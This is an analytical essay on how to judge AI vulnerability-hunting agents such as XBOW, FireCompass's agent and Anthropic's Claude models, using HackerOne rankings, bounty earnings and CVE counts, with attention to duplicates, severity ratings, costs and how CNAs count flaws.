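The criticism is much stronger if it is about the variety of flaws submitted. In its 2025 report, HackerOne published its first figures on hackbots, its name for AI hacking agents. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that hackbots made more than 1,100 submissions, nearly half of them valid. Cross-site scripting, or XSS, made up 78 percent of the valid ones. An XSS flaw lets an attacker plant a script in a web page so that it runs in another visitor's browser.

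These figures are mostly about XBOW. Expert Insights' *HackerOne*, a summary of the same report, says that only six hackbots submitted reports that year and that more than 560 of their reports were valid. XBOW's total of nearly 1,060 suggests that its agent submitted more than nine in ten of all hackbot reports. HackerOne's 49 percent validity rate for all hackbots also matches the rate XBOW's own counts give for reports with an outcome.

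About 437 of the 560 valid reports (78 percent) were for XSS. The five hackbots other than XBOW submitted only about 80 reports in total. Even if all of those were valid XSS reports, more than 350 of XBOW's roughly 480 valid reports would also be for XSS. By this estimate, at least about three quarters of XBOW's valid reports were for one type of flaw.

XBOW's blog post gives no such breakdown, but it lists a "full spectrum" of flaws, from remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server, to exposed passwords and keys. That list is consistent with the XSS share, because it needs only one example of each type. The XSS share also helps explain the severity ratings. A typical XSS flaw, in which the victim has to click a link, scores 6.1 in CVSS version 3.1, which is rated medium.

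An XBOW researcher who posts as moyix said in the Hacker News thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* that the findings were real and many were quite critical. He agreed that there was a lot of XSS, but said the main reason was that XSS is very common. HackerOne's statistics don't support that explanation, because XSS made up 13,197 of the platform's 84,900 valid reports in the same year, or about 16 percent, and the hackbots' share was five times as high.

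A better explanation is the way XBOW checks its findings. Its agent passes each candidate finding to a separate automated validator before anyone reports it. For XSS the check is simple and reliable, because the planted script either runs in a browser or doesn't. Flaws without such a clear test are harder to confirm, so an agent that has to confirm its findings will report fewer of those flaws.

Other practitioners made similar points at the time. Ellis thought such tools find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm because language models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile, which covered data leaks, XML exposure, XSS, command injection and access control. She called these some of the more basic things that automation can find. She didn't dismiss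 them as rudimentary, but considered them "surface material" compared with more in-depth campaigns.

Koran and Ellis were talking about how hard the flaws are to find, while Prins was talking about how much they matter to a business. Neither remark means that the flaws were harmless. Command injection can give an attacker control of a server, and HackerOne named remote code execution alongside XSS among the flaws that hackbots find consistently. These flaws are predictable, with a clear link between what the attacker sends and what comes back.

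De Moor rejected the claim that XBOW's findings were low-level and promised to publish more complex examples. The company already had one prominent finding, a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' product for remote access to company networks. The flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. Examples like this are good evidence of what the agent can do at its best, but they don't show how often it does so, and a company naturally publicizes its best findings.

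De Moor acknowledged to Bloomberg, in an article that The Star republished, that XBOW does poorly when a flaw comes from a product's design. On a medical website, for instance, someone has to specify that prescriptions are private. XBOW won't infer that a pharmacist may see many patients' prescriptions while one patient may not see another's.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd have a commercial interest in this dispute because they sell access to large numbers of human hackers, and XBOW has one because it sells an alternative to hiring them. Koran has no obvious stake, and her view is closer to that of the platforms.

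### FireCompass's answer to the criticism

FireCompass used its 2026 run to argue that AI agents don't mostly find trivial flaws. Of its 101 rated reports in the quarter, 14 were critical, 51 high, 36 medium and none low. Critical and high reports made up 64.4 percent, about twice XBOW's share.

However, organisations accepted only 19 of the agent's reports that quarter, so at least 46 of the 65 critical and high reports had not been accepted. At most 18 of those 46 could still have been open, so at least 28 must have been closed as duplicates, informative or not applicable. FireCompass doesn't state who assigned the severity ratings. Some may be its own, because on HackerOne the finder proposes a severity first.

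The company's percentage covers only 101 of the quarter's 150 reports. The other 49 have no rating, and organisations marked exactly 49 reports as informative, meaning that they considered no action necessary. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the company left out the informative reports, a third of the agent's output. The 65 critical and high reports make up 43 percent of all 150. That is still above the 32 percent that HackerOne gave for the whole platform in April 2026, but the platform's figure probably covers only confirmed flaws.

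FireCompass also cited its low rate of "not applicable" reports (4 percent, compared with XBOW's 3 percent) as proof of precision. These rates leave out "informative" reports, which made up a third of FireCompass's total. FireCompass's staff had checked each finding for exploitability and scope before submission, so in these 49 cases the organisation receiving the report disagreed with them about whether the finding mattered.

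The types of flaw are a better argument for FireCompass. Only 6 of the quarter's reports were about reflected XSS, in which a link carries the script. The largest groups were information disclosure (25), misconfiguration (19), improper access control (18), IDOR (17) and improper authentication (16). In 2025 HackerOne still said that hackbots would probably find IDORs at scale in future. In one of FireCompass's examples, the agent changed a company identifier in a request and received another customer's personal data. To recognise that as a flaw, an agent has to understand that the data belongs to someone else, which is close to what de Moor said XBOW couldn't do with prescriptions.

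Some of the other examples are severe but not difficult. One login page accepted a default username and password, and one website exposed a secret key in the code it sends to every visitor. The company counted only five business-logic flaws in the quarter. In the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague similarly said that AI is good at finding familiar flaws at scale but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse.

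FireCompass's counts cover submitted reports, and the company doesn't say which types of flaw the 19 accepted reports described. The counts suggest that AI agents look for a wider range of flaws than XBOW's agents mostly did a year earlier, but they are weaker evidence that agents succeed across that range.

### Does a duplicate count as a success?

FireCompass mainly defends its low acceptance rate by arguing that duplicates are real findings. Counting the 58 duplicates with the 19 accepted reports gives 77 genuine flaws, or 51.3 percent of the 150 reports. The company concluded that its agent was good at finding flaws and that "speed of submission" had held back its rank. It had paid for one shift of human reviewers a day rather than three, so findings waited in a queue while competitors reported the same flaws.

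If two hackers find the same flaw independently, the one who reports it an hour later is no less skilled. Who reported first matters even less to anyone worried about misuse, because a criminal can exploit a flaw until someone repairs it, whether or not it has been reported. Organisations take 62 days on average to resolve a report, according to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026*.

A duplicate report isn't always a separate, valid discovery. It can duplicate a report that the organisation rejected as not applicable, for which HackerOne deducts five points. It can also duplicate a report that is already public, in which case the finder may have read about the flaw rather than discovered it. Organisations may also close several reports from the same finder as duplicates because a single repair fixes them all. XBOW's engineers noticed that large programmes often contain many copies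 of one website, which are likely to share flaws, so they grouped similar sites to avoid wasted effort. FireCompass doesn't say what its 58 duplicates were duplicates of, so at most 77 of its reports with an outcome were genuine flaws. FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) includes a note that HackerOne didn't check the figures.

The claim about speed is harder to accept. FireCompass says other researchers had reported the flaws "minutes or hours" earlier, but it gives no times. A single daily shift delays a finding by about a day at most, or a few days if nobody works at weekends, so it can explain a duplicate only if the original report arrived during that delay.

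If an organisation leaves a reported flaw open for 62 days and the agent finds it at a random moment in that time, there is a 1 in 62 chance that the original report is less than a day old. At that rate, the review queue would have caused only about one of 58 duplicates. The real number is probably higher, because FireCompass gave priority to targets that programmes had only just added. Many hackers test new targets at once, so a day's delay matters much more there. Without the dates of the original reports, nobody can tell whether the queue caused five duplicates or forty.

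An agent with a high share of duplicates is also less original, because others find most of the real flaws it finds. Sprague similarly argued that adding more AI models brings little variety when they have learned from similar data and examine the same targets. XBOW did better by this measure. Duplicates made up 208 of its 641 accepted and duplicate reports, or 32 percent, compared with 75 percent for FireCompass.

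That doesn't prove that XBOW's agent was more original, because it had far fewer AI rivals than FireCompass's did. Only six hackbots submitted reports on HackerOne in the year to June 2025, and their roughly 560 valid reports were less than 1 percent of the platform's total. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of "AI-driven volume" on HackerOne to February 2026. Submissions more than doubled, and the third quarter of 2026 was the busiest on record. Lee attributes a rise in duplicates in open-source programmes partly to many researchers running AI tools on the same code. FireCompass's agent probably faced the same problem, although it tested websites rather than source code.

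HackerOne hasn't published a newer count of reports from autonomous agents. Its 2026 report covers 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, about 9 percent more than the year before, but doesn't count those from agents separately. Agents' reports are also harder to distinguish from people's now that so many human hackers use AI tools to find flaws and write reports.

The duplicates matter more to a customer whose systems others have already tested. An organisation with a busy bug bounty programme would have learned about at most 19 new flaws from FireCompass's 150 reports, plus any among the 18 still open. An organisation whose systems nobody had tested before might have learned about all 77.

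## What do bounty earnings measure?

Bounty earnings are a stricter record than reputation. A duplicate report on HackerOne still earns two reputation points but normally earns no money, and reports to vulnerability disclosure programs normally earn none either. Earnings are harder to interpret than they look, though, because the size of a bounty depends on who is paying as well as on what the finder found, and the total leaves out what the finder spent.

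### How organisations price a flaw

An organisation with a bug bounty programme usually publishes a table listing a payment amount or range for each severity level. It sets the amounts according to its budget and the harm it fears. The payment doesn't depend on how long the finder worked.

Suppose a small online shop and a large software company both have the invoice flaw, where changing a customer number reveals a stranger's invoice. The prices here are invented:

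| Who has the flaw | Reported first | Reported second | Reported to a VDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | $350 | $0 | $0 |
| Software company | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

Finding the same flaw takes the same skill each time, but it may earn the finder $4,000, $350 or nothing.

Because only the first person to report a flaw is paid, a hunter's income depends on how fast organisations fix flaws. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that a flaw stays in the code until someone fixes it. The longer that takes, the more likely another hunter will spend days finding the same flaw and get nothing.

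Real prices vary far more than those in the table. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice put most payouts for medium-severity flaws at around $500, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*. GitHub's invitation-only tier pays $7,500 for a flaw of that severity. OpenAI offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Apple pays up to $2 million for chains of flaws like those used in the most sophisticated attacks, and bonuses can raise that above $5 million.

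Most of the money also comes from a few programmes. HackerOne's programmes paid $81 million in the year to June 2025, and the 100 largest paid $51 million of it, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* (2025). Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that there were over 1,950 programmes and that the top ten paid $21.6 million. So about 5 percent of the programmes paid 63 percent of the money. A hunter who won every bounty from one of the other 95 percent that year would have earned about $16,000 on average, while the average top-ten programme paid more than $2 million.

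### What a payment proves

The best argument for counting earnings is that they are hard to fake. A company can choose which findings and ranks to advertise, but to earn a bounty it has to convince an organisation that has a financial reason to refuse. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on 25 open-source systems, relies on this by using 40 flaws that bug bounty programmes had already validated and paid for.

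Outsiders can rarely check the total, because companies report their own earnings and some programmes keep the amounts secret. The bug hunter stealthcopter, who tests WordPress plugins, wrote in *Splashing around in the shallow end* that one programme's terms forbid discussing the size of its bounties. Published totals may therefore be too high or too low.

Organisations also refuse to pay for some genuine flaws. Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, reported one through Bugcrowd, whose triager rejected it because he hadn't supplied a video. Rogers objected that he could easily stage one without exploiting anything, then contacted the software's developer, who fixed the flaw. Such disputes are common. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues found in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* that hunters' biggest challenge was communication problems, including unresponsive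 staff and arguments over grading.

An organisation has little reason to pay for a flaw that doesn't exist, so a bounty is strong evidence that the flaw was real. The lack of a bounty is much weaker evidence that a reported flaw wasn't real, so an agent's verified earnings are best treated as a lower limit on what it can find.

### What human hunters have earned

Bounty income is uneven in older data on human hunters. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* reviews a book chapter by Ryan Ellis and colleagues, who studied 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7 percent of participants who sold ten or more bugs received 1,622 bounties, and the other 93 percent received 2,523. Sridhar and Ng, one of whom worked at HackerOne, cite a figure that the top 7 percent of hackers submitted nearly 40 percent of valid reports.

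Even the top bounty hunters earned little. The six most successful on HackerOne sold about 27 bugs each and earned an average of $16,544 a year, and the top seven at Facebook averaged $34,255. Trail of Bits thought they were probably security professionals hunting on the side.

Google's bounty programme for Chromium, the open-source code behind its browser, once paid $60,000 for one submission. That is more than three and a half times what the average top hunter on HackerOne earned in a year from about 14 bugs. A hunter's total for one year can therefore depend more on one large bounty than on their usual ability.

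High earnings don't require broad skill either. Trail of Bits suggested that someone can get very good at a few types of critical bug, set up scanners and alerts, and wait for new programmes to open. It also suspected that some top accounts were teams. The same doubts apply to an AI agent that repeats one kind of test across thousands of sites.

HackerOne has described hunting as more lucrative, claiming in an undated post that its top earners made 2.7 times as much as the average software engineer in their home countries. The market has also grown since Ellis's data. Red Hot Cyber reported that the top 100 hunters had earned a combined $31.8 million. It gave no period, but if the figure covers the same year as the $81 million, those 100 people received 39 percent of that total.

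Earnings depend heavily on hours spent hunting, as HackerOne's own success stories show. Its *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI* profiles Hacktus, one of 77 people who have earned more than $1 million on the platform. He made $8,000 in his first year, hunting part-time, and $100,000 in the next. He may have improved a lot, but he hardly became twelve times as skilled. He passed $1 million with more than 1,500 valid findings, or less than $700 each, counting only the first million.

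Human hunters also don't pursue money as consistently as a business would. Using HackerOne data from 2014 to 2020, Sridhar and Ng estimated that a programme that raised its bounties by 10 percent would get only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports (a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). They concluded that hunters work largely for reasons other than money. But when Akgul and colleagues surveyed and interviewed hunters, they found that rewards and learning were the main benefits and that reputation was one of the least important.

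Both results could be right, since a student who hunts at weekends may care about the money but have no more time to hunt when bounties go up. Either way, it is hard to compare two hunters' earnings without knowing how much they worked, and the platforms don't publish that.

### How the market changed in 2026

An earnings figure also depends on when the hunter earned it, because AI tools have changed both how many reports hunters submit and what organisations will pay for. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne received 130 percent more reports than a year earlier, according to Lee, and 22 percent more than in the second quarter. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026), the company's programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and its AI triage system now rejects about 70 percent of the reports it analyses.

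Some programmes stopped paying. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026. He told Computer Weekly, in *Vulnerability reports* (2026), that more than 15 percent of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities before 2025, and fewer than 5 percent did from 2025 onwards. The database company Turso retired its programme in May. It complained that a poor report took perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to its long-running Internet Bug Bounty in March.

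Sprague told Zorz that total payouts to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and faster still in the third quarter. That is well above the 9 percent growth in valid reports on HackerOne in the year to June, but far below the growth in submissions. The periods don't match exactly, but the average valid report seems to have earned more and the average submission less.

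Payouts per active hunter on BugHunt, a Brazilian platform, fell by about 43 percent in the year to September 2026. Exame's *Número de hackers ativos mais que dobra com IA, diz BugHunt* (2026) reports that total payouts rose 22.6 percent, while the number of active hunters (people who submitted at least one report) rose 115 percent (1.226 ÷ 2.15 ≈ 0.57). The average reward rose 17 percent, so the number of rewards rose by only about 5 percent (1.226 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.05). Much of the fall in payouts per hunter reflects beginners, since 78 percent of active hunters were submitting their first report, up from 64 percent.

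Organisations are also changing which flaws they pay for. Sprague expects routine medium-severity findings to earn less, because programmes have less reason to pay outsiders for flaws that automated tools find easily. In May 2026, GitHub announced that it would give merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings, and by July it had split its programme into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google went further in April by changing its rewards for Android, its devices and Chrome to favour "categories that remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find".

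Bounty earnings from different years are hard to compare. An agent that finds the same flaws in 2027 as in 2025 may earn much less, because other people's agents now find them too. If its earnings hold steady, it has probably improved. Rising earnings could come from better hacking or from higher prices for the most serious flaws.

### Who still gets to submit

The platforms have also made it harder to submit reports. HackerOne now requires hunters to verify their identity before they submit to bounty programmes, though not to VDPs, and lets organisations set stricter thresholds and limit report volume on public programmes. Its AI agents handle nearly half of all reports, including clear cases of spam, duplicates and invalid findings. If the finder comments on a report that an agent closed, the report goes back to a person. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on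 these simpler decisions, but this is the company's own assessment.

These changes probably help established hunters, whose reports no longer wait behind as much spam, and hurt newcomers. In February 2026, Node.js stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new researchers without a Signal score. These researchers must either earn a score by getting reports accepted elsewhere or contact the project's security team directly. An AI company with a long record on HackerOne therefore has an advantage over a company with an equally good agent but a new account.

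Submission limits can also keep out reports of genuine flaws. Apple now caps the number of reports a researcher can have open, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. It reached the limit after sending Apple only five reports in 2026. Researchers can ask for a higher cap, and Apple has since contacted Bynario and is reviewing its submissions. But when Bynario reached the limit, its bounty earnings would have reflected Apple's capacity to read reports more than Bynario's ability to find bugs.

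### What AI agents earn and what they cost

An AI agent mostly uses computing power in place of a hunter's hours, and its operator gets a bill for it. Developers could therefore publish costs alongside earnings, but few do.

In 2025, De Moor admitted that XBOW's agent earned less than it cost to run, but he gave no figures. He told CyberScoop that the system was "quite compute intensive and not cheap", and that many payouts were still to come. Many of the agent's successes were reports to vulnerability disclosure programs, which normally pay nothing. The loss doesn't show that the agent was bad at finding flaws. XBOW was also raising money at the time, and first place on the leaderboard was probably worth more to it than the bounties.

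FireCompass published its computing budget of about $5,000 a month but not its bounty income. Over three months it spent about $15,000 and organisations accepted 19 reports, so it needed about $790 per accepted report to cover its computing costs. Sridhar and Ng give a median bounty of $800, so at that older price the agent would have just covered them.

The real result could be better, because most of FireCompass's reports were rated high or critical, and those should pay more than the median. It could also be worse, because organisations had resolved only six of the 19 reports and typically pay after the repair. Reviewers' salaries would add to the cost. FireCompass says $5,000 a month is less than a junior penetration tester's salary, so even one full-time reviewer would more than double the cost.

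The 58 duplicates matter even more. If the agent had been the first to report those flaws and had earned $800 for each, it would have made about $61,600 in total, four times its computing costs, without being any better at finding flaws.

No developer of a highly ranked agent appears to have since published a comparison of its bounties with its costs. An earlier tool, PropertyGPT, reportedly earned $8,256 in bounties for 12 previously unknown flaws, or $688 each, a figure Prins quoted without a cost. Anthropic published both earnings and costs, though for simulated theft rather than bounties. In October 2025 it ran agents on 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, none of which had known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws and wrote attacks worth $3,694, at a cost of $3,476 for using the model. That cost includes the contracts where it found nothing, which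 a list of bounties would leave out.

Joseph Thacker, a bounty hunter, uses the term "hackbot singularity" for the point at which an agent earns more in bounties than it costs. He expects operators to then run as many agents as they can, on every programme that accepts them. Well-funded companies are no longer the only ones building such agents. *We built a hackbot* (2026) describes how two hunters known as rez0 and xssdoctor combined their AI tools into a system meant to work through a list of bounty targets on its own.

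*be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* argued that if XBOW's result had meant what people took it to mean, large companies' AIs should have dominated the platforms by 2026, yet humans were still hunting there. The post appeared at about the time the surge in AI reports began, so the argument is weaker now. But the surge doesn't prove that agents are profitable, because submitting a report takes so little effort that people can send in thousands even if they earn little.

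*The bug bounty market is bifurcating* (Alex, 2026) is one such operator's account of what his AI system did in five months. He is a land surveyor who doesn't write code. The system produced 166 findings, and he made 74 submissions across six platforms, which earned $96 in total, or about $1.30 per submission. Seven of the findings have CVEs in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, so the income probably understates the system's ability.

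## What does a count of CVEs say about the finder?

The land surveyor whose AI system earned $96 in bounties also received seven CVEs in the same five months. Different people decide on bounties and CVEs. An organisation pays a bounty with its own money, whereas assigning a CVE takes a CNA only time. CVEs are useful as evidence because anyone can look up the record and, for open-source software, usually read the fix. But a CVE count combines decisions by many organisations that judge and count flaws differently.

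### How CNAs count flaws

In May 2026 there were 510 CNAs, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By August the number had passed 530, and one of them, GitHub, had published more than 7,000 CVEs that year (Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026)). All of them follow the CVE Program's rules, but the rules leave the hardest points to each CNA's judgement, such as how much evidence is enough and how many flaws a report describes.

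Each CVE should cover one "independently fixable" flaw. If engineers could repair one problem and leave another in place, the two should get separate CVEs. A CNA that can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable should assign only one CVE, which lowers the count. But a CNA that can't tell whether a report describes a vulnerability at all should lean towards assigning a CVE, so that people have a name for the problem while they argue about it. This raises the count.

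An AI agent can get one CVE or ten for the same insight. If it notices that ten programs mishandle the same kind of file, it gets one CVE when they all contain the same faulty library, but ten when ten teams each made the mistake in their own code.

One finding can also produce two CVEs. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, and four of the findings have two CVEs each. One of these combines a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's terminal code with another in its memory management, which lets a local user gain privileges they shouldn't have. Each flaw presumably received its own CVE. The other three findings have the same description under both numbers, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

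A flaw in a hosted web service usually gets no CVE. The rules don't let CNAs refuse one merely because the product runs in the cloud, but they recommend a CVE only for flaws that are public or soon will be, and most strongly for flaws that could do significant harm or that require someone other than the supplier to act. When the online shop repairs its invoice page, no customer has to install anything, and the shop may never mention the flaw in public. Most of the accepted reports behind XBOW's and FireCompass's ranks were probably of this kind, so they would add little or nothing to a CVE count. The GlobalProtect flaw that XBOW found was different because customers run that software themselves, but it would count only once even though it affected more than 2,000 hosts.

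A count can also change after publication. CNAs may merge several CVEs into one, split one into several, or reject a record because the flaw turned out not to exist.

### A policy that multiplied the numbers

The Linux kernel developers became a CNA in February 2024 and issued their first eight CVEs on 20 February. By 1 May they had assigned 977, according to figures relayed in Coopersmith's *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (2024). At least 362 of those were for bugs from 2022 or earlier, which the team was adding from another database. *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024), by the security vendor TuxCare, counted over 1,100 more in May alone. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* (2025) reports that the kernel team went from issuing no CVEs to issuing the third most of any CNA in 2024 and the most in 2025.

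The number of kernel CVEs rose because of how they were assigned, not because the kernel got worse. Jones (2024), a member of the team that assigns them, describes the method in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. Three members read every change to the stable versions of the kernel and voted on it. A change with three votes got a CVE, and the team discussed those with two. They chose 863 of 16,514 changes, or about 5 percent. They looked for crashes, memory errors, data leaks and similar problems, but did not try to judge how serious a bug was or whether an attacker could reach it. Jones argues that people run the kernel in so many configurations that a bug nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another.

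Other CNAs do consider whether realistic use would trigger a flaw. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, for example, require that an attacker can reach it in a normal, supported configuration. A finder who reported the same sort of crash to the Foundation and to a CNA without this requirement could receive two CVEs if realistic use would trigger the crash, but only one if it wouldn't.

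TuxCare complained that the kernel's CVEs were mostly for trivial bug fixes. Jones denied this, saying that a fix for a broken LED driver, for instance, would never get a CVE. But by June 2024 his team had rejected 65 of its own assignments after outsiders challenged them. Engineers at SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, had been especially active in pointing out CVEs that duplicated older ones or were unwarranted. Other such CVEs may have gone unchallenged, since checking a CVE takes effort and few people have a reason to do it.

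AI tools have since raised the total much further. A typical kernel release used to fix about 500 flaws with CVEs. By August 2026 the figure was approaching 2,000, according to a Phoronix article quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most of the new CVEs are lower priority, often in old or obscure drivers. An AI company could therefore collect a long list of kernel CVEs without finding any flaw that many users need to worry about.

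### Biases that are older than AI

The criticism that CVE counts mislead is much older than AI agents. Christey and Martin maintained two of the main public vulnerability databases and were tired of seeing people use them to compare the security of rival products. Their *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) describes four biases in the data, all of which also affect comparisons of finders.

A researcher's choice of software and method creates selection bias. In August 2008, one researcher used a crude but effective method to find symlink flaws, which let an attacker use a file-system shortcut to steer a program to the wrong file. These finds caused a significant spike in ten years of data on symlink flaws. Later, two researchers who concentrated on one product became two of the most prolific disclosers of the period. An AI agent that runs one good test across many programs can produce a similar spike.

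Publication bias can make a finder's public record understate their skill. For example, a prominent researcher of flaws in industrial control systems stopped publishing the details because they gave his new business a competitive advantage.

The last two biases concern how people record flaws. Abstraction bias is Christey and Martin's term for differences in the unit of counting. For example, one database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives each flaw its own. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and rating a flaw. Researchers tend to overestimate severity, and suppliers tend to underestimate it. A vague report often gets the worst possible score because the scorer can't rule anything out.

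*Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, makes the same criticism using a mousetrap analogy. A caught mouse proves that the house had at least one mouse and that someone set a trap well. Similarly, a project may have many repaired flaws because its developers looked harder. The number of mice caught is better evidence about the trapper than about the house, but it still depends on how many traps they set and how many mice were in the house.

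### From 37,966 candidates to 230 CVEs

Anthropic's dashboard is unusually detailed, giving the number of findings at each stage between discovery and a CVE. The table shows the counts as of 2 November 2026. The models include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding flaws.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | |
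| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |
| CVEs | 230 | 4.5% of those reported |
| GHSAs | 503 | 9.9% of those reported |

Anthropic passes some of the possible flaws its models flag to six outside firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge whether it is real and write a report for the maintainers. The firms confirmed 94.2 percent. That figure counts a flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it, for example because the maintainer has decided that the code isn't supposed to withstand such an attack.

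Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers came through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that they may contain false positives. The 94.2 percent therefore applies to a more carefully checked group than most of what maintainers received. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers. Some were probably already known, but Anthropic says that it and its partners also lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

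About one in 165 candidates (230 of 37,966, or 0.6 percent) and one in 22 reports have become CVEs. GitHub's advisories bring the total number of identifiers to 733, but a finding can have both kinds, so they may cover fewer than 733 flaws. At most 14 percent of the reported findings have either kind of identifier.

Most findings without a CVE have not had time to get one, so a low share of CVEs doesn't mean that the rest were wrong. Maintainers have to read the report, agree with it, fix the code and publish an advisory. Anthropic leaves the decision on an advisory to them, and some fix the flaw and publish nothing. Even after a CNA has assigned a CVE, the record can stay hidden until the agreed secrecy period ends. Anthropic's public list has 95 CVE records, so outsiders can't yet examine the other 135.

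Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings when Garrity (2026) examined the figures in June for *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Even if all 629 patches that existed in November were for those findings, 61 percent of the findings would still have had no known patch about five months later.

The CVE count also grows on a different schedule from the discoveries. Between June and September, Anthropic's candidates rose 14 percent, from 23,019 to 26,153, while its published advisories rose from 88 to 462. The June advisory count may leave out identifiers that were assigned but still secret. Even so, a reader who followed only the advisories would have thought the models had become five times as productive.

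From June to November the models added about 15,000 candidates, and Anthropic reported about 3,500 more findings to maintainers, roughly one for every four new candidates. Garrity estimated in June that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first 60 days. At this stage Anthropic's CVE count mostly measures how quickly people can check, report and repair flaws, and is a poor guide to how many its models can find.

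### Who gets the credit?

A CVE record has a field for credits, which should make a finder's successes easy to count. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, tried such a count in April 2026. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google would use Mythos Preview to find flaws. Anthropic had claimed thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities but listed almost none of them.

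The search found 75 CVE records that contained the word "Anthropic". Of these, 35 were about flaws in Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, or in software connected to them. The other 40 credited the company's researchers or their partners. Only one, CVE-2026-4747 in FreeBSD, was explicitly attributed to Glasswing, so anyone checking the announcement's claim that month could use only that CVE. The announcement and the search are consistent, since Anthropic was counting what its models had found and VulnCheck was counting what CNAs had published.

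The 40 records also covered only five projects. Mozilla had issued 28 of them for its Firefox browser, and nine more were for wolfSSL, an encryption library. The other three were for NGINX, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. All 28 Firefox records credit the same seven people "using Claude from Anthropic".

CNAs fill in the credit field as they like, and some credits are ambiguous. The OpenSSL record credits two researchers at AISLE and one at Anthropic. Both companies could honestly claim the flaw, so adding up several AI companies' lists would count some flaws twice. In a separate check of Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings, Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

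The credit on a CVE also doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Naveen Sunkavally, the researcher who reported CVE-2026-34197, a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ, called it "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". He gave the model a couple of basic prompts and a target to test on. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that he also said Claude often finds things that interest him but that he wouldn't bother to report as CVEs. His CVE count therefore depends on his own standards as well as the model's ability.

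Many finders don't mention AI. Kjoelen (2026), in *The Mythos Hype Index*, counted fewer than 200 CVEs that credited a language model by 12 May 2026. Kjoelen, who works for the security company Barracuda, acknowledged that many organisations may use such tools without naming them. Any list of AI-found CVEs therefore includes only the cases in which someone wanted to name the AI, and companies that sell AI have the strongest reason to do so.

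By September, Anthropic had added many more findings to its ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) tried to reconcile the figures but couldn't. The dashboard reported 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. The main ledger contained 82 CVEs, and the separate list of CVEs contained 70. For GHSAs, the two figures were 77 and 49. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

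Timing may explain some of the mismatch. Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its embargo ends, and it had updated the ledger in bulk only twice. But that doesn't explain why two lists of public CVEs differ, and Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly.

Garrity's doubts about the share of valid findings are less convincing. He questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent were valid because the company had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. But the withdrawn findings made up only 9 percent of the 2,736 in the ledger, which fits the claim fairly well. They outnumbered the fixed ones because maintainers are slow to fix flaws. The claim's main weakness is that it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed.

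### How severe were the flaws?

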